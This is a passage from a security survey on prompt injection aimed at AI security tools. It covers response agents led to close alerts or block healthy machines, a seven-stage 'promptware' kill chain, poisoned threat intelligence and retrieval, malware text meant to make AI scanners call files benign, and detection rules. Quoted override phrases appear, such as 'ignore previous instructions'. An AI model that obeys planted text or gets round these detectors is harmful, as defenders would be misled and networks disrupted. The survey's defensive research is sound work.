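Other recent systems change their behaviour during an attack. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot, tested on eight penetration-testing agents, that adapts its false replies to what the agent has just done. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a router that sends a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application, where a working exploit does not harm the original.

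Attackers can also adapt to traps. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave attacking agents a policy for leaving a machine alone when they suspected a trap, which helped them spend their limited budget on real targets. *Say Shibboleth* cites tests of a penetration-testing agent called Rouxii, which recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the telltale signs, but only 19% without the list. However, agents keep acting on traps that they say they have recognised, according to research cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*.

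### Agents that respond to an intrusion

A response agent acts on the defender's network. Depending on its permissions, it may close an alert, disconnect a computer or change the rules for what counts as suspicious. Guan lists incident response among the jobs where an agent must read untrusted text while holding powerful credentials. Experiments on tools with fewer permissions suggest how an attack on a response agent might go, although none tested such an attack in a working SOC.

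Getting an agent to close an alert requires the least from the attacker. In the Watchtower experiment, planted text often corrupted recommendations, and an agent that acted on those recommendations alone would close the alert and let the intruder continue.

An attacker could also use the agent to disrupt healthy machines. The summary in LevelBlue's test named the wrong workstation. A response agent that acted on a similar summary might disconnect the payroll computer and leave the real source online. The attacker would have caused an outage without breaking into the payroll computer. After repeated false alarms of this kind, the security team might also switch the agent off.

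Changes to rules could do damage for longer. Suppose planted text causes the agent to misidentify an address as an approved scanner's and add an exception for it. The SIEM would then ignore later attacks from that address, even if their log entries contain no planted text. Deleting the original log entry would not remove the exception, which is now part of the defender's configuration.

Such actions are hard to spot because they are the agent's normal work. A closed alert looks like hundreds of others and doesn't stand out the way an access token in a review does. Requiring human approval for serious steps, as in the containment features that Google is previewing, reduces the risk. But an analyst who approves a step based on the agent's summary may be relying on text that the attacker has influenced, and summaries were the easiest output to corrupt in the Watchtower experiment.

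The choice of model will probably make a large difference, as it did in Shah's tests with cloud logs. The agents in those tests were repairing faults, so the results are only a rough guide to how often a response agent would isolate the wrong machine.

### How one injection can persist and spread

An exception in a detection rule keeps working after the model has finished reading the planted text. Brodt and colleagues collected cases in which injected prompts had lasting or spreading effects, and proposed the name "promptware" for prompts that act like malware. They arrange an attack in seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe ordinary intrusions:

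1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the model's prompt.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusal to act on it.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model find out which files, tools and data it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives in a place the application will read again.
5. Command and control: the model regularly fetches new instructions from the attacker.
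6. Lateral movement: the text spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

Planted text can persist in an email or document until a search retrieves it, or in the assistant's long-term memory, where it becomes part of every later conversation. In a 2024 demonstration called Morris II, an AI assistant stored an email containing planted text and later retrieved it while writing a reply. The text made the assistant leak data and copy the text into its outgoing mail, which could infect the recipient's assistant. In another demonstration that year, text planted in ChatGPT's memory made it check a GitHub page for new instructions.

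Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, none of which involved a security tool. The longest attack went through five of the seven stages. Their table lists four or more stages for none of the three cases from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. That makes 22 cases with four or more stages, but the paper's text gives the number as 15 in one place and at least 21 in another. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend mainly reflects what researchers have shown to be possible.

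Only two of the 36 attacks used prompts for command and control. When an agent could run code, attackers or researchers tended to install ordinary malware and control the computer through that. A penetration-testing agent that opens a reverse shell gives an attacker the same opportunity. The attacker then no longer needs the model, so a defence that watches only prompts would miss the rest of the attack.

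Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can skip or combine stages of the kill chain, and that the line between injection and jailbreaking is often unclear. They offer the kill chain as an aid to thinking and "not a rigid taxonomy". They also count stages generously in places. A malicious email in a mailbox can count as both initial access and persistence, even if the assistant reads it only once. For two attacks on office assistants, their table lists the automatic retrieval of a document as privilege escalation, which doesn't match the definition of a jailbreak as overcoming a refusal. A stricter count would give some of these attacks fewer stages and make them look less like malware.

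Developers still protect AI systems less well against the later stages of an attack. Brodt and colleagues found many defences against injection and jailbreaking, but only three kinds each against command and control and lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. A SOC could face the same problem if its agents save case notes and use them in later investigations. Planted text from one alert might enter the notes and influence a different agent weeks later. After finding such text, the team would need to check the notes, memories and rules that its agents had written since that alert.

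## Attacks through shared threat intelligence

Organisations share threat intelligence so that others can act on it. A false claim in a shared report can therefore mislead many organisations, while a false note in one SOC's case files misleads only that SOC. An attacker who gets a false claim into one report may affect networks they have never contacted.

### From a report to a blocklist

Threat intelligence teams collect vendors' reports, feeds of indicators, and posts from hacker forums and social media. They watch informal sources because news can appear there first. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites a study that found relevant tweets up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed a flaw. But anyone can post on social media or start a security blog, and some feeds accept indicators from their users.

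Language models can summarise or translate this material and extract indicators from it. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes an experimental pipeline that first strips menus, scripts and styling from a report's web page, leaving plain text. A model then extracts the domains, network addresses and file hashes involved in the attack, along with details such as whether the attacker registered a domain or hijacked someone else's website. Other software can search the resulting structured data or use it for blocking.

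Whoever writes the report can influence this process. Removing scripts also removes any text planted in them, but a paragraph in white text would probably survive, with no sign to the model that it had been invisible. SentinelOne's prompt treats explicit statements as the strongest evidence and instructs the model to ignore weak hints. This discourages guessing, but an attacker can also state falsehoods explicitly.

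Fewer teams use language models to produce intelligence from their own incidents. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, only three of whom used models this way. Ten exchanged intelligence through platforms such as the widely used, open-source MISP, and 13 expected AI to add inaccuracies to shared data. Vasan and colleagues also asked three recent models to convert an analyst's findings to STIX, a standard machine-readable format for threat intelligence. All three preserved the findings, and they would presumably preserve false ones too.

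### False content, obeyed instructions and copied errors

False content can mislead a model without including any instructions. For example, a report might name an innocent company's website as a criminal's server, which could mislead a human reader too. Attackers planted false evidence long before language models were used to analyze it. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) gives the example of Olympic Destroyer, malware from 2018 that Sandworm made to look like the work of another group, Lazarus.

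A model may also follow planted text, such as a hidden instruction to leave a certain domain out of the list of indicators. This is prompt injection, which is different from treating a false report as true.

Finally, an error may spread when other organisations import the result. An attacker may have caused the error, but models also misread honest reports. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute these misreadings mainly to the source material, in which evidence is intertwined, crowdsourced and liable to change.

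These problems need different remedies. A model that ignores every instruction in its data can still treat a well-written lie as fact. Checking the indicators in the model's answer won't reveal any that planted text caused it to leave out. Neither measure removes a false indicator that partners have already imported.

### Fake security news

Shafee and colleagues tested how easily fake text gets into a threat intelligence pipeline. They describe five stages: collecting text, analysing it with a machine-learning model, having analysts validate the results, scoring the threats and acting on them. The analysts' decisions can also become training data for the model. The fake texts contain no instructions to a model, so they are adversarial text but not prompt injection.

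The researchers started with 11,074 security tweets. A small neural network picked out the three most important words or word fragments in each tweet. GPT-4o kept these and rewrote the text around them so that the tweet was no longer about security. One example in the paper looks like a warning about a critical flaw in a software library but announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module. Its initials, RCE, normally stand for remote code execution, a serious kind of flaw. Three analysts discarded 1,340 fakes that did not resemble security news.

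A specialised classifier labelled 97% of the remaining fakes as security-related, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 68% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers had used the specialised classifier to test and refine their instructions for writing the fakes, which may explain part of its higher rate. The task was also only to classify whether a text concerned security. A notice about a harmless module wastes an analyst's time but gives the defender nothing false to block. The figures therefore don't show how often a model would accept a false report about a real threat as true.

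Shafee and colleagues also tried to flood the pipeline with 110,740 paraphrases of genuine tweets and 23,547 versions with details such as product names swapped. The specialised classifier let through 88% of the paraphrases and 82% of the altered tweets. Accepting a paraphrase is not really an error, since it is still about security. The attack relies on volume, and the study did not measure how well analysts coped with it.

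In the poisoning attack, the researchers gradually added 9,402 fakes to the classifier's training data as examples of genuine security news. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of security tweets the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The score was still 0.90 after 4,500 fakes but fell to 0.57 after all 9,402. By then the classifier missed about half of the genuine security tweets.

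This attack works only if analysts approve thousands of fakes and the team retrains its model on their decisions. In the experiment, the analysts knew the texts were fake and judged only whether they resembled security writing. A working analyst could look up a vulnerability number and find that it did not exist. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that organisations rarely disclose confirmed poisoning of a threat intelligence platform. The closest public cases they mention are false claims of data breaches, which news outlets and feeds often repeat before anyone verifies them.

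### Poisoned retrieval

Many AI assistants answer questions from a library of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the passages most similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. *TRIS* (2026) explains that an attacker can write a few documents that rank highly for one question and contain a false answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the attacker does not need access to the library, because the system may collect text from public websites and forums.

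Threat intelligence is especially exposed because few sources cover a new domain or hacking group. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an invented blog post about a domain that an attacker planned to use later. The post said that an investigation had found the domain harmless and that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it. The VirusTotal claim could be true, since the attacker had not used the domain yet. When asked about the domain, the model called it benign based on this post alone.

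The post also recommended suppressing alerts for the domain. The same wording could lead a model to repeat this advice to an analyst, which would be treating false content as true, or lead an agent to suppress the alerts itself, which would come close to obeying an instruction.

Jia and colleagues' defence gives each document an authority score based on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. Reports rarely cite one another explicitly, so a language model infers a citation when a newer document continues the discussion in an older one. The basic score A of document i is:

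A(i) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ s(j, i) A(j)

Here n is the number of documents, and the sum covers every document j that cites i. The term s(j, i) is the share of j's total citation weight that goes to i. A document therefore scores well when high-scoring documents cite it. The system lowers the scores of old documents and adds credit for the author's earlier work. It then retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest authority.

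With the score in use, the model answered that it did not know whether the domain was malicious. In five further tests, each with ten poisoned passages about a known hacking group, it answered correctly in four. In the other, it found only poisoned passages and declined to answer.

The library contained only about 300 excerpts, and the attacker did not try to defeat the score. A real attacker could publish several posts that build on one another or use a respected author's name. The score also penalises a genuine discovery by an unknown researcher for the same reason it penalises the attacker's blog. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, although they note that first reports matter most in threat intelligence.

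Jin and Shin address false claims within a single report. Their system identifies which techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, an attacker used. Several models read the whole report and propose techniques. The system accepts those they all agree on, and the models debate the rest using evidence from the report. When tested on reports with conflicting claims, passages from unrelated reports, or wording that obscured the real evidence, the system's precision fell about half as much as that of leading general models, including GPT-5.5. But it can check a claim only against the rest of the report, so a false report that is consistent could still pass, and it doesn't further check claims that every model accepts.

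### Planted instructions in threat intelligence

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often a threat intelligence assistant obeys planted text. Results from other assistants may not apply, because many tests ensure that the model reads the text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) gives the example of placing it in the latest email and asking the model to answer that email. When an assistant searches a large library of reports, the planted text has to rank above other documents before the model will read it. A pipeline that extracts indicators from every new report doesn't have this barrier, since the model reads each one.

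Agents that import feeds face a similar risk. In April 2026, an automated audit by the security company Snyk (2026) flagged an add-on that lets an AI agent share intelligence through MISP. The add-on's instructions include switching on automatic imports from community feeds, so the agent could read and act on text from strangers. Snyk rated the risk medium, and the audit does not include a working attack.

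Planted text could also change which sources an assistant treats as reliable. In a separate investigation, Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. These companies wanted publicity, and the assistants were not security tools. But if a threat intelligence assistant stored a similar instruction about an attacker's blog, it could keep treating that blog as reliable.

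### How copying removes the context

Defenders copy one another's work on a large scale. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 8.4 million copies of YARA rules in 1,853 repositories and found that the vast majority were duplicates. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) already called false positives a major concern in sharing indicators. An indicator that appears in many places may look well confirmed even if every copy comes from the same report.

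Copying can also separate an indicator from its explanation. The security company Forcepoint published a report on prompt injections found on websites. AlienVault, whose Open Threat Exchange is a sharing platform, turned the report into an entry. OffSeq then republished that entry in its own database as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which lists five domains as indicators of compromise and leaves the description column empty. Someone who imports only that list can't tell whether a domain belongs to a thief, a prankster or the victim of a hack.

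Unit 42's list of websites with planted text has a similar problem. One entry is the page with the "cabbage" instruction, an essay on accessibility settings. Unit 42 rates the instruction as low severity, its category for playful, protective or otherwise non-malicious text. But the list puts the essay alongside phishing sites without repeating the rating, so a tool that imports the list automatically could block the essay. Unit 42 also lists payment links at Stripe and PayPal. If an import tool shortened a Stripe link to its domain, it could block payments to honest businesses.

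### How to report an attack without repeating it

Security reports, including Unit 42's, often put brackets around the dot in a dangerous domain so that nobody can open it with a careless click. A prompt injection has no equally simple safe form, because it works by being read. A report that quotes one in full delivers it to every AI tool that reads the report, including tools the attacker never targeted. Yet researchers still mostly record prompt injections as exact strings, according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026).

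Unit 42's article opens with a note advising readers not to give it to an AI agent. A "Directive for AI agents" follows, telling them to treat the content as educational and not to follow commands in it, visit the listed links, or use optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from images.

This warning has a weakness because it is itself an instruction inside the data. It is unnecessary for a model that ignores all instructions in web pages, which should ignore the warning too. But a model that follows such instructions may follow the warning and still follow a planted instruction further down the page.

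The opening warning may work better as information than as an instruction. An agent that took it literally would not read the article at all, and the defender would lose the indicators. As information, the warning could help a model interpret the commands below it as quotations in a security article. But an attacker can put the same warning above a real attack, so an AI analyst can't treat it as proof that a page is safe.

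The harness may also prevent the warning from reaching the model in time. A retrieval system splits an article into passages, so the model may receive a quoted attack without the warning. Software may also run OCR on every image before the model receives any text. Defenders have good reason to do this because, as SentinelOne notes, reports often show commands and code only in images.

Unit 42 shows most of the planted text in screenshots, which hides it from tools that read only text. But some of the image descriptions, which web pages include for people who cannot see the pictures, repeat the wording, and one contains the complete "cabbage" instruction.

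Unit 42 does not report testing the warning in its article. A useful test would give models the article with and without the warning and compare how often they followed the quoted commands. The team running an AI analyst can also put its own warning in the harness, which is a more trustworthy source for the model than the article. Even a warning there made little difference for most detectors in the tests with adaptive code comments.

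Publishers can also leave out an attack's exact wording. McHugh proposes describing an attack by its components, such as where the text was hidden and what it was meant to do. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes sharing a fingerprint that captures a prompt's approximate meaning but makes the original hard to reconstruct. The fingerprint was designed to protect users' privacy, but sharing it instead of the prompt would also avoid passing on a working attack. Both approaches make it harder for other researchers to reproduce an attack exactly.

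### One false report, from blog to block

Suppose an attacker wants to stop hospital staff from reaching payroll.example, the website of a fictional company that handles their wages. The attacker starts a blog under the name of a made-up security firm and describes a real ransomware campaign, copying genuine file hashes from a vendor's report. The attacker then falsely claims that payroll.example controls the ransomware, and adds an instruction in white text at the bottom of the post for AI readers to record every indicator as confirmed.

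Hospital A's software collects the post because it mentions ransomware. A rule that holds back reports from unknown authors until a person has read them could stop the attack here, but it would also delay genuine discoveries.

The model then extracts payroll.example along with the genuine hashes. It could do this even without the white text, because the post states the false claim. If it also follows the white text, it marks the domain as confirmed. Asking a second model to reread the post may not help, since nothing in the post contradicts the claim. A better check would use facts the attacker does not control, such as the domain's registration date and the hospital's own logs, which show staff visiting the site every month for years.

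Next, Hospital A publishes the indicators on a sharing platform under its own name. An analyst who opened the original post would see that it came from a firm with no history and could remove the domain or mark it as unverified, but one who read only the model's summary might approve the domain.

Hospital B imports the entry and sees Hospital A, which it trusts, as the source, rather than a week-old blog. Hospital C has already imported and republished the entry, so B appears to have two confirmations of the claim. B could require two independent original sources before it blocks a domain, but this works only if A and C have kept the link to the blog post.

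Hospital B's firewall blocks payroll.example overnight, and in the morning staff cannot open their payslips. The firewall could have recorded visits for a day before blocking the domain, which would have shown hundreds of employees using it normally. But if the domain did control ransomware, the attacker could do serious damage during that day. SentinelOne recommends narrow, easily reversed blocks for legitimate websites that attackers have hijacked, and such blocks would limit the harm here too.

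Hospital A eventually discovers the mistake and deletes its entry. Hospital B's block stays in place unless the platform passes on the deletion and B's software acts on it. An expiry date would remove the block eventually, but C's republished copy could bring it back at the next import.

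## How a prompt attack is described so that others can detect it

The hospitals in the payroll example exchanged a domain name. A firewall can check a domain exactly, because a connection either goes to that domain or it doesn't. A file hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, can also be checked exactly, because two organisations that hash identical files get the same result. Attackers can change a hash by altering one byte of the file, but replacing a blocked domain takes them some money and effort.

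An attack made of words leaves no such fixed trace. An attacker can reword a sentence in seconds, and the new version may affect a language model just as strongly. The same words can also be harmless elsewhere. An order to ignore earlier instructions is suspicious in a login name but normal in an article about prompt injection. A person describing such an attack for others can record its exact words, which are easy to match but also easy to change, or its meaning, which is harder to change but also harder to match reliably.

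### Indicators of prompt compromise

Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, introduced the indicator of prompt compromise (IoPC), a pattern in text sent to a model that points to exploitation, abuse or misuse of the model. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his proposal. Defenders would search their records of prompts and answers as they already search logs, and would block or at least monitor what they found. Roccia (2025) sorts the indicators into four categories:

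- Prompt manipulation covers attempts to steer the model, such as injections, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in comments or code.
- Abusing legitimate functions means using a model's normal abilities for an attack, for example to write malware or a convincing scam.
- Suspicious patterns include reused templates, disguised Unicode characters and chains of instructions that redirect an agent's tools.
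- Abnormal outputs are answers that suggest a compromise, such as one that reveals a password or the operator's instructions.

Text planted for an AI analyst to read falls mainly under prompt manipulation. Abuse of legitimate functions is a different problem, because the attacker is the person using the model and may not need to trick it. Abnormal outputs don't quite fit the definition, which concerns text sent to a model, but the category is useful because it would include the credentials that Guan's planted text made a code reviewer publish. It would not help detect a successful suppression, because a "benign" verdict on a malicious file looks like any other benign verdict.

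Roccia also doubts that "promptware", the name Brodt and colleagues use, is a helpful label. He points out that a prompt is not software in the usual sense and that "promptware" often refers only to prompt injection.

Searching for any of these indicators requires a record of the prompts. The threat intelligence software company dogesec notes that organisations rarely log prompts as thoroughly as other security data. A SOC can fix this more easily for an AI analyst than for an office chatbot, because the SOC's own harness builds every prompt and can save a copy.

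### PromptIntel and NOVA rules

In October 2025, Roccia announced PromptIntel, a public collection of adversarial prompts that other researchers can add to. Each record contains the text of the prompt and details such as its category, its severity, the models involved and the hashes of any related malware. In November 2025, Ben McCarthy added a prompt that requests code to receive commands over a network, run them and send back the results. The record lists GPT-4 as the model and includes six malware hashes. Another record contains a jailbreak that gives the model a werewolf persona and forbids it to refuse.

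Neither of these prompts is meant to fool an AI analyst, so a SOC that imports the whole collection will get many entries that have little to do with planted text. The SOC may still want them for other purposes, such as monitoring how its staff use chatbots.

McCarthy's record also includes a NOVA rule. NOVA is Roccia's open-source framework for finding adversarial prompts, and its rules resemble YARA rules. A rule can combine three kinds of test:

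1. A keyword test looks for exact words or for a regular expression, which is a formula that matches a family of similar strings.
2. A semantic test measures how close the text is in meaning to a sentence written by the rule's author, who also sets the minimum similarity.
3. A model test puts a question about the text to a language model.

Software usually measures how similar two texts are in meaning by turning each into a long list of numbers and comparing the lists. Lowering the minimum similarity score lets a rule match texts that are less similar. The sample rule in Nova Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection* sets the minimum at 0.6, and McCarthy's rule sets it at 0.2.

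The last part of a rule is a condition that combines the tests. According to dogesec, NOVA rules still work when attackers reword their prompts, but this depends on the condition. In simplified form, McCarthy's condition is:

"socket" AND ("receive_command" OR "subprocess" OR "connection") AND ("execute" OR "send") AND (similar meaning OR the model agrees)

A socket is a program's end of a network connection. Because the condition requires the word "socket", an attacker can evade the rule by asking for the same program without using that word, even if the semantic test and the model both detect the request. The sample rule in the Nova collection joins its tests with "or" instead, so one match is enough. This makes rewording less effective, but a mistake in any of the three tests can cause a false alarm.

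The model test has a further weakness. The judging model has to read the attacker's words, so planted text could target it as well as the AI analyst. Attackers can also download the public rules and revise their text until no rule matches, much as the attacking model did in *ALIBI*. NOVA's developers warn on its download page that users should expect bugs and incomplete features, and they give no detection rates there.

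The published rules include one for hidden Unicode characters and several for the habits of particular hacking groups, such as Forest Blizzard. The Unicode rule could also match flag emojis, as Microsoft's email search did at first.

### Putting a prompt into STIX

Organisations already exchange threat intelligence in STIX, so dogesec's developer David Greenwood looked for a way to represent prompts in it. STIX separates observables, which record facts such as the existence of a file, from indicators, which record an analyst's judgement and a detection pattern. Version 2.1 has observable types for files, domains and processes but none for prompts.

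Greenwood therefore defined a custom observable called "ai-prompt" that contains only the prompt's text. A separate indicator holds the category, the analyst's confidence and the detection pattern. If analysts change their minds about what the prompt was for, they can revise the indicator without changing the observable.

In Greenwood's first version, the pattern matched only a prompt identical to the recorded one. He rejected this design because an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing the prompt, changing its formatting or inserting a few characters. His second version puts the complete NOVA rule in the pattern field and sets the pattern type to "nova". STIX indicators can already carry YARA rules in this way, so the change doesn't require a new edition of the standard. The table shows how he converts a PromptIntel record.

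| Part of the record | STIX object |
|---|---|
| Contributor's name | Identity |
| Text of the prompt | Custom "ai-prompt" observable |
| NOVA rule, title and category | Indicator |
| Each malware hash | File |
| Each name in the attacker field | Threat actor |

Converting records automatically can introduce errors. McCarthy's record has "anonymous researcher" in the attacker field, so the conversion would create a threat actor with that name and link it to the rule. It would also set the indicator's confidence to zero, because it copies the average user rating and nobody had rated the prompt. A recipient might conclude that analysts distrusted the rule.

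Greenwood's objection to literal strings is convincing when attackers deliberately avoid detection, but the attackers behind the malware found so far have been less careful. Several copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word, so a search for that exact comment would find all their scripts. Greenwood's first pattern would still have missed them, because it requires the whole prompt to equal the recorded text, and a planted comment reaches the model inside a much longer prompt. STIX patterns can also match part of a text or use a regular expression, which would solve this problem but not the problem of paraphrase.

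A team can use both kinds of pattern. Filigran offers a connector that imports PromptIntel into OpenCTI, Filigran's threat intelligence platform. For each prompt, the connector creates an indicator with the literal text, and a second indicator if the record has a NOVA rule. Organisations that haven't installed NOVA can store a NOVA rule but not run it, so having the literal text as well is useful to them.

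Neither a STIX pattern nor a NOVA rule captures the circumstances that make a prompt dangerous. Greenwood criticises STIX patterns for ignoring a system's permissions and what its software does with the model's answer, but a NOVA rule also examines only the text. The SOC that receives the indicator has to work out whether its own AI analyst could do any harm by obeying the prompt. The observable also contains the full text of the attack, so the SOC should be careful about letting an AI assistant summarise the import.

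### What Agent Threat Rules catch

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is another open format, with more than 400 published rules for detecting attacks on AI agents. Each rule specifies a pattern and the field to search for it, such as the text sent to the model or the arguments an agent passes to a tool. Each rule also includes test cases, so anyone can check that it matches the attack it was written for and ignores a harmless example.

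Unlike the NOVA developers, the ATR project publishes results on outside test sets. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports the share of attacks in each set that the rules detect (the recall).

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected in the wild | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of attack | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
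| PromptBench | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 0.0% |

Both garak results come from NVIDIA's tool for testing language models. People who share jailbreaks online tend to copy successful ones, so a collection of these jailbreaks contains many recurring phrases that a regular expression can match. The wider garak set covers many more kinds of attack, and the rules miss over 60% of it, so a team that saw only the 98.0% result would greatly overestimate its protection.

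The project attributes the differences to its reliance on regular expressions, which match attacks with a recognisable structure but miss the same idea phrased differently. Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. Those tests check only whether a rule catches the wording its author had in mind.

Paraphrase probably does not explain all the low scores. AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of plain requests for harmful content, which a rule for prompt injection would rarely be expected to match. PromptBench mainly tests whether a model can still do its task when someone alters the wording of the prompt, for instance with typing errors. The score of zero on PromptInject is more worrying, because it tests attempts to make a model abandon its task.

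Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a useless rule that flagged every prompt would score 100% on all eight sets. Help Net Security gives no false-alarm rate for ATR. For high-risk actions, the project recommends combining the rules with other measures, including human review and running agents in an isolated environment.

None of the eight sets consists of text planted in malware or logs, so the results are weak evidence of how many such attacks the rules would catch in a SOC. An attacker there can paraphrase just as easily, however.

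### Searching malware collections

Analysts need an example of planted text before they can write a rule to detect it. In September 2026, Talos released CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network), an open-source toolkit that helps them find examples. It searches file metadata, so analysts do not have to download or run malware. They look for what Talos calls cognitive artifacts, which include embedded prompts, the web addresses of AI services, code that coordinates several models, and text written to mislead an AI scanner.

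CAIRN sorts its finds into three tiers:

1. The file contains text related to AI.
2. The file contains a combination of traces suggesting that its AI functions work.
3. Analysts have confirmed that the file belongs to a named malware family.

An analyst can then look for related files, such as those that share an uploader, a domain or an AI provider. This helps connect samples whose wording differs, but a shared uploader is weak evidence of a shared author.

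The second tier suits malware that uses AI better than malware that tries to fool it. A file with an embedded prompt, an AI service's address and code to act on the reply may well have a working AI function. FRUITSHELL contains no such code. Even malware written to use AI can contain these traces without having a working AI function. Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reports that the public sample of CLOSEDQUORUM, which lets four models vote, could not work because its access keys were placeholders.

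Infobae also reports that Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented malware families with built-in AI but found only nine, several of them researchers' demonstrations. Months of work with CAIRN turned up another 20 samples that nobody had reported. These figures are for malware that uses AI, so they aren't comparable with the 84 samples of planted text he described in October.

Malware that uses AI has to contact a model, so defenders can also look for that traffic. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports Talos's advice to watch for an unfamiliar Windows program that sends similar requests to several AI services within a short time. Text planted to manipulate an AI analyst produces no traffic of its own, so defenders have to search for the text itself or for what the AI analyst does after reading it.

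*Month of Google TI Search* (Rob_P, 2025) includes a VirusTotal query that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" or "do not analyze" in AI-written descriptions of files. The query returns only files that the AI also judged malicious. It can find planted text that the AI detected and did not follow, but it misses the most important cases, in which the text led the AI to label the file benign.

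A search for files that the AI labeled benign but several antivirus engines labeled malicious would be better at finding successful attacks, though an analyst would have to sort through the many ordinary mistakes it also returned. Another of Rob_P's search terms, "DAN", is the name of a famous jailbreak but could also match a programmer's name.

### Catalogues of techniques

Analysts also need common names for what an attacker did, so that they can recognise the same method in differently worded attacks. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, as ATT&CK does for ordinary intrusions. Greenwood links his prompt indicators to ATLAS techniques, which describe what the attacker wants to achieve with a prompt, because an IoPC category describes only how the prompt behaves.

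ATLAS includes a case study of Skynet, the prototype that tried to make an AI tool report no malware. PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* reproduces it as eight steps with eight techniques, from the attacker's preparations to the attempted theft of files. According to the record, both the prompt injection and the theft failed, but the case is still classified as an "incident", so anyone who counts incidents without reading the notes would include a failed prototype.

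PromptRiskDB's copy also labels the step in which a model reads Skynet's text as "Direct", although by the usual definition it is an indirect injection. Two careful analysts could label the same attack differently, and a search for one label would miss the other analyst's report.

Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025), in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, offer a more detailed catalogue for the security company HiddenLayer. They intend it to fit under the broad prompt injection entries in ATLAS and in OWASP's list of the main risks to applications that use language models. The lowest level is the prompt itself, which they consider too dependent on context to reuse or compare easily. They therefore group similar prompts into techniques, and similar techniques into tactics. For example, forging a tool call and forging part of a conversation are two techniques within the tactic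 of context manipulation.

Parker and colleagues keep the attacker's objective separate because a prompt rarely reveals it. This makes sense for many attacks, but text planted in malware can state the objective openly. Skynet's author, for example, dictated the verdict that the model should give. Parker and colleagues also accept that a malicious prompt may use no special technique. The comment in FRUITSHELL is close to this, since it is little more than a false description of the script.

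MISP also has labels of this kind. Its users can attach entries from shared catalogues, called clusters, to the intelligence they exchange. According to Help Net Security, CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre that leads MISP's development, has added a cluster based on Agent Threat Rules. Analysts can use it to give an attack a shared name, but attaching the label does not run any of the rules.

Catalogues can also make a product look more effective than it is. The ATR project reports rules for all ten categories in OWASP's list for AI agents and for 78 of the 85 techniques (91.8%) in another catalogue, SAFE-MCP. A technique counts as covered if a rule addresses it, however many attacks of that type the rule misses. The same rule set detected nothing in two of its eight tests.

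### Gaslight described in four ways

Gaslight, the Mac malware with 38 fake system messages, shows what each kind of description can do. SentinelLABS published the malware's hash. The string rule, semantic rule and technique label below are illustrations that nobody has tested on real files.

| Description | Small change that defeats it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the program | Altering one byte | Practically none |
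| String rule for repeated data markers and a Markdown fence | Using different markers | Templates, AI tools and copies of security reports |
| Semantic rule for fake failures in an analysis session | Replacing the failures with a report of success | Programs with genuine error messages |
| Label for context manipulation | Switching to a plain lie in a comment | Genuine logs or quotations that someone misreads as forged |

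#### The hash

Apple's XProtect rule for Gaslight relies entirely on the hash. A matching file is almost certainly the same program. But the hash covers the whole program, so Gaslight's author could evade the rule by changing the version number and leaving the planted text as it is. The author could also copy all 38 messages into new malware, and the hash would not connect the two.

A hash of the text block alone would still match after a change elsewhere in the program, but it would fail if the author corrected a single spelling mistake in the text. The defender would also have to extract exactly the same block from each file before hashing it.

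#### The string rule

A YARA rule could require at least ten copies of Gaslight's marker, the word DATA in double curly brackets, together with a Markdown fence. The rule would detect any program containing this text, unless the author had encoded or compressed the text. Replacing the curly brackets with square ones would defeat the rule.

That change might also weaken the attack, because the author chose the marker to imitate a harness. But an author who knows that a target uses square brackets can switch to them without weakening the attack. A good string rule should therefore match text that the attack needs, so that removing it makes the attack less effective.

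A rule that matches double curly brackets would raise false alarms because many programs use them to mark where a template should insert a name or a date. Limiting the rule to compiled Mac programs would remove most of these false alarms but miss the same messages in a script. A rule that matches Skynet's order to forget earlier instructions would not find Gaslight's fake fault reports. The text that Check Point Research found in Skynet also contains several misspellings, and a string rule that matches them would work well until someone corrected them.

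#### The semantic rule

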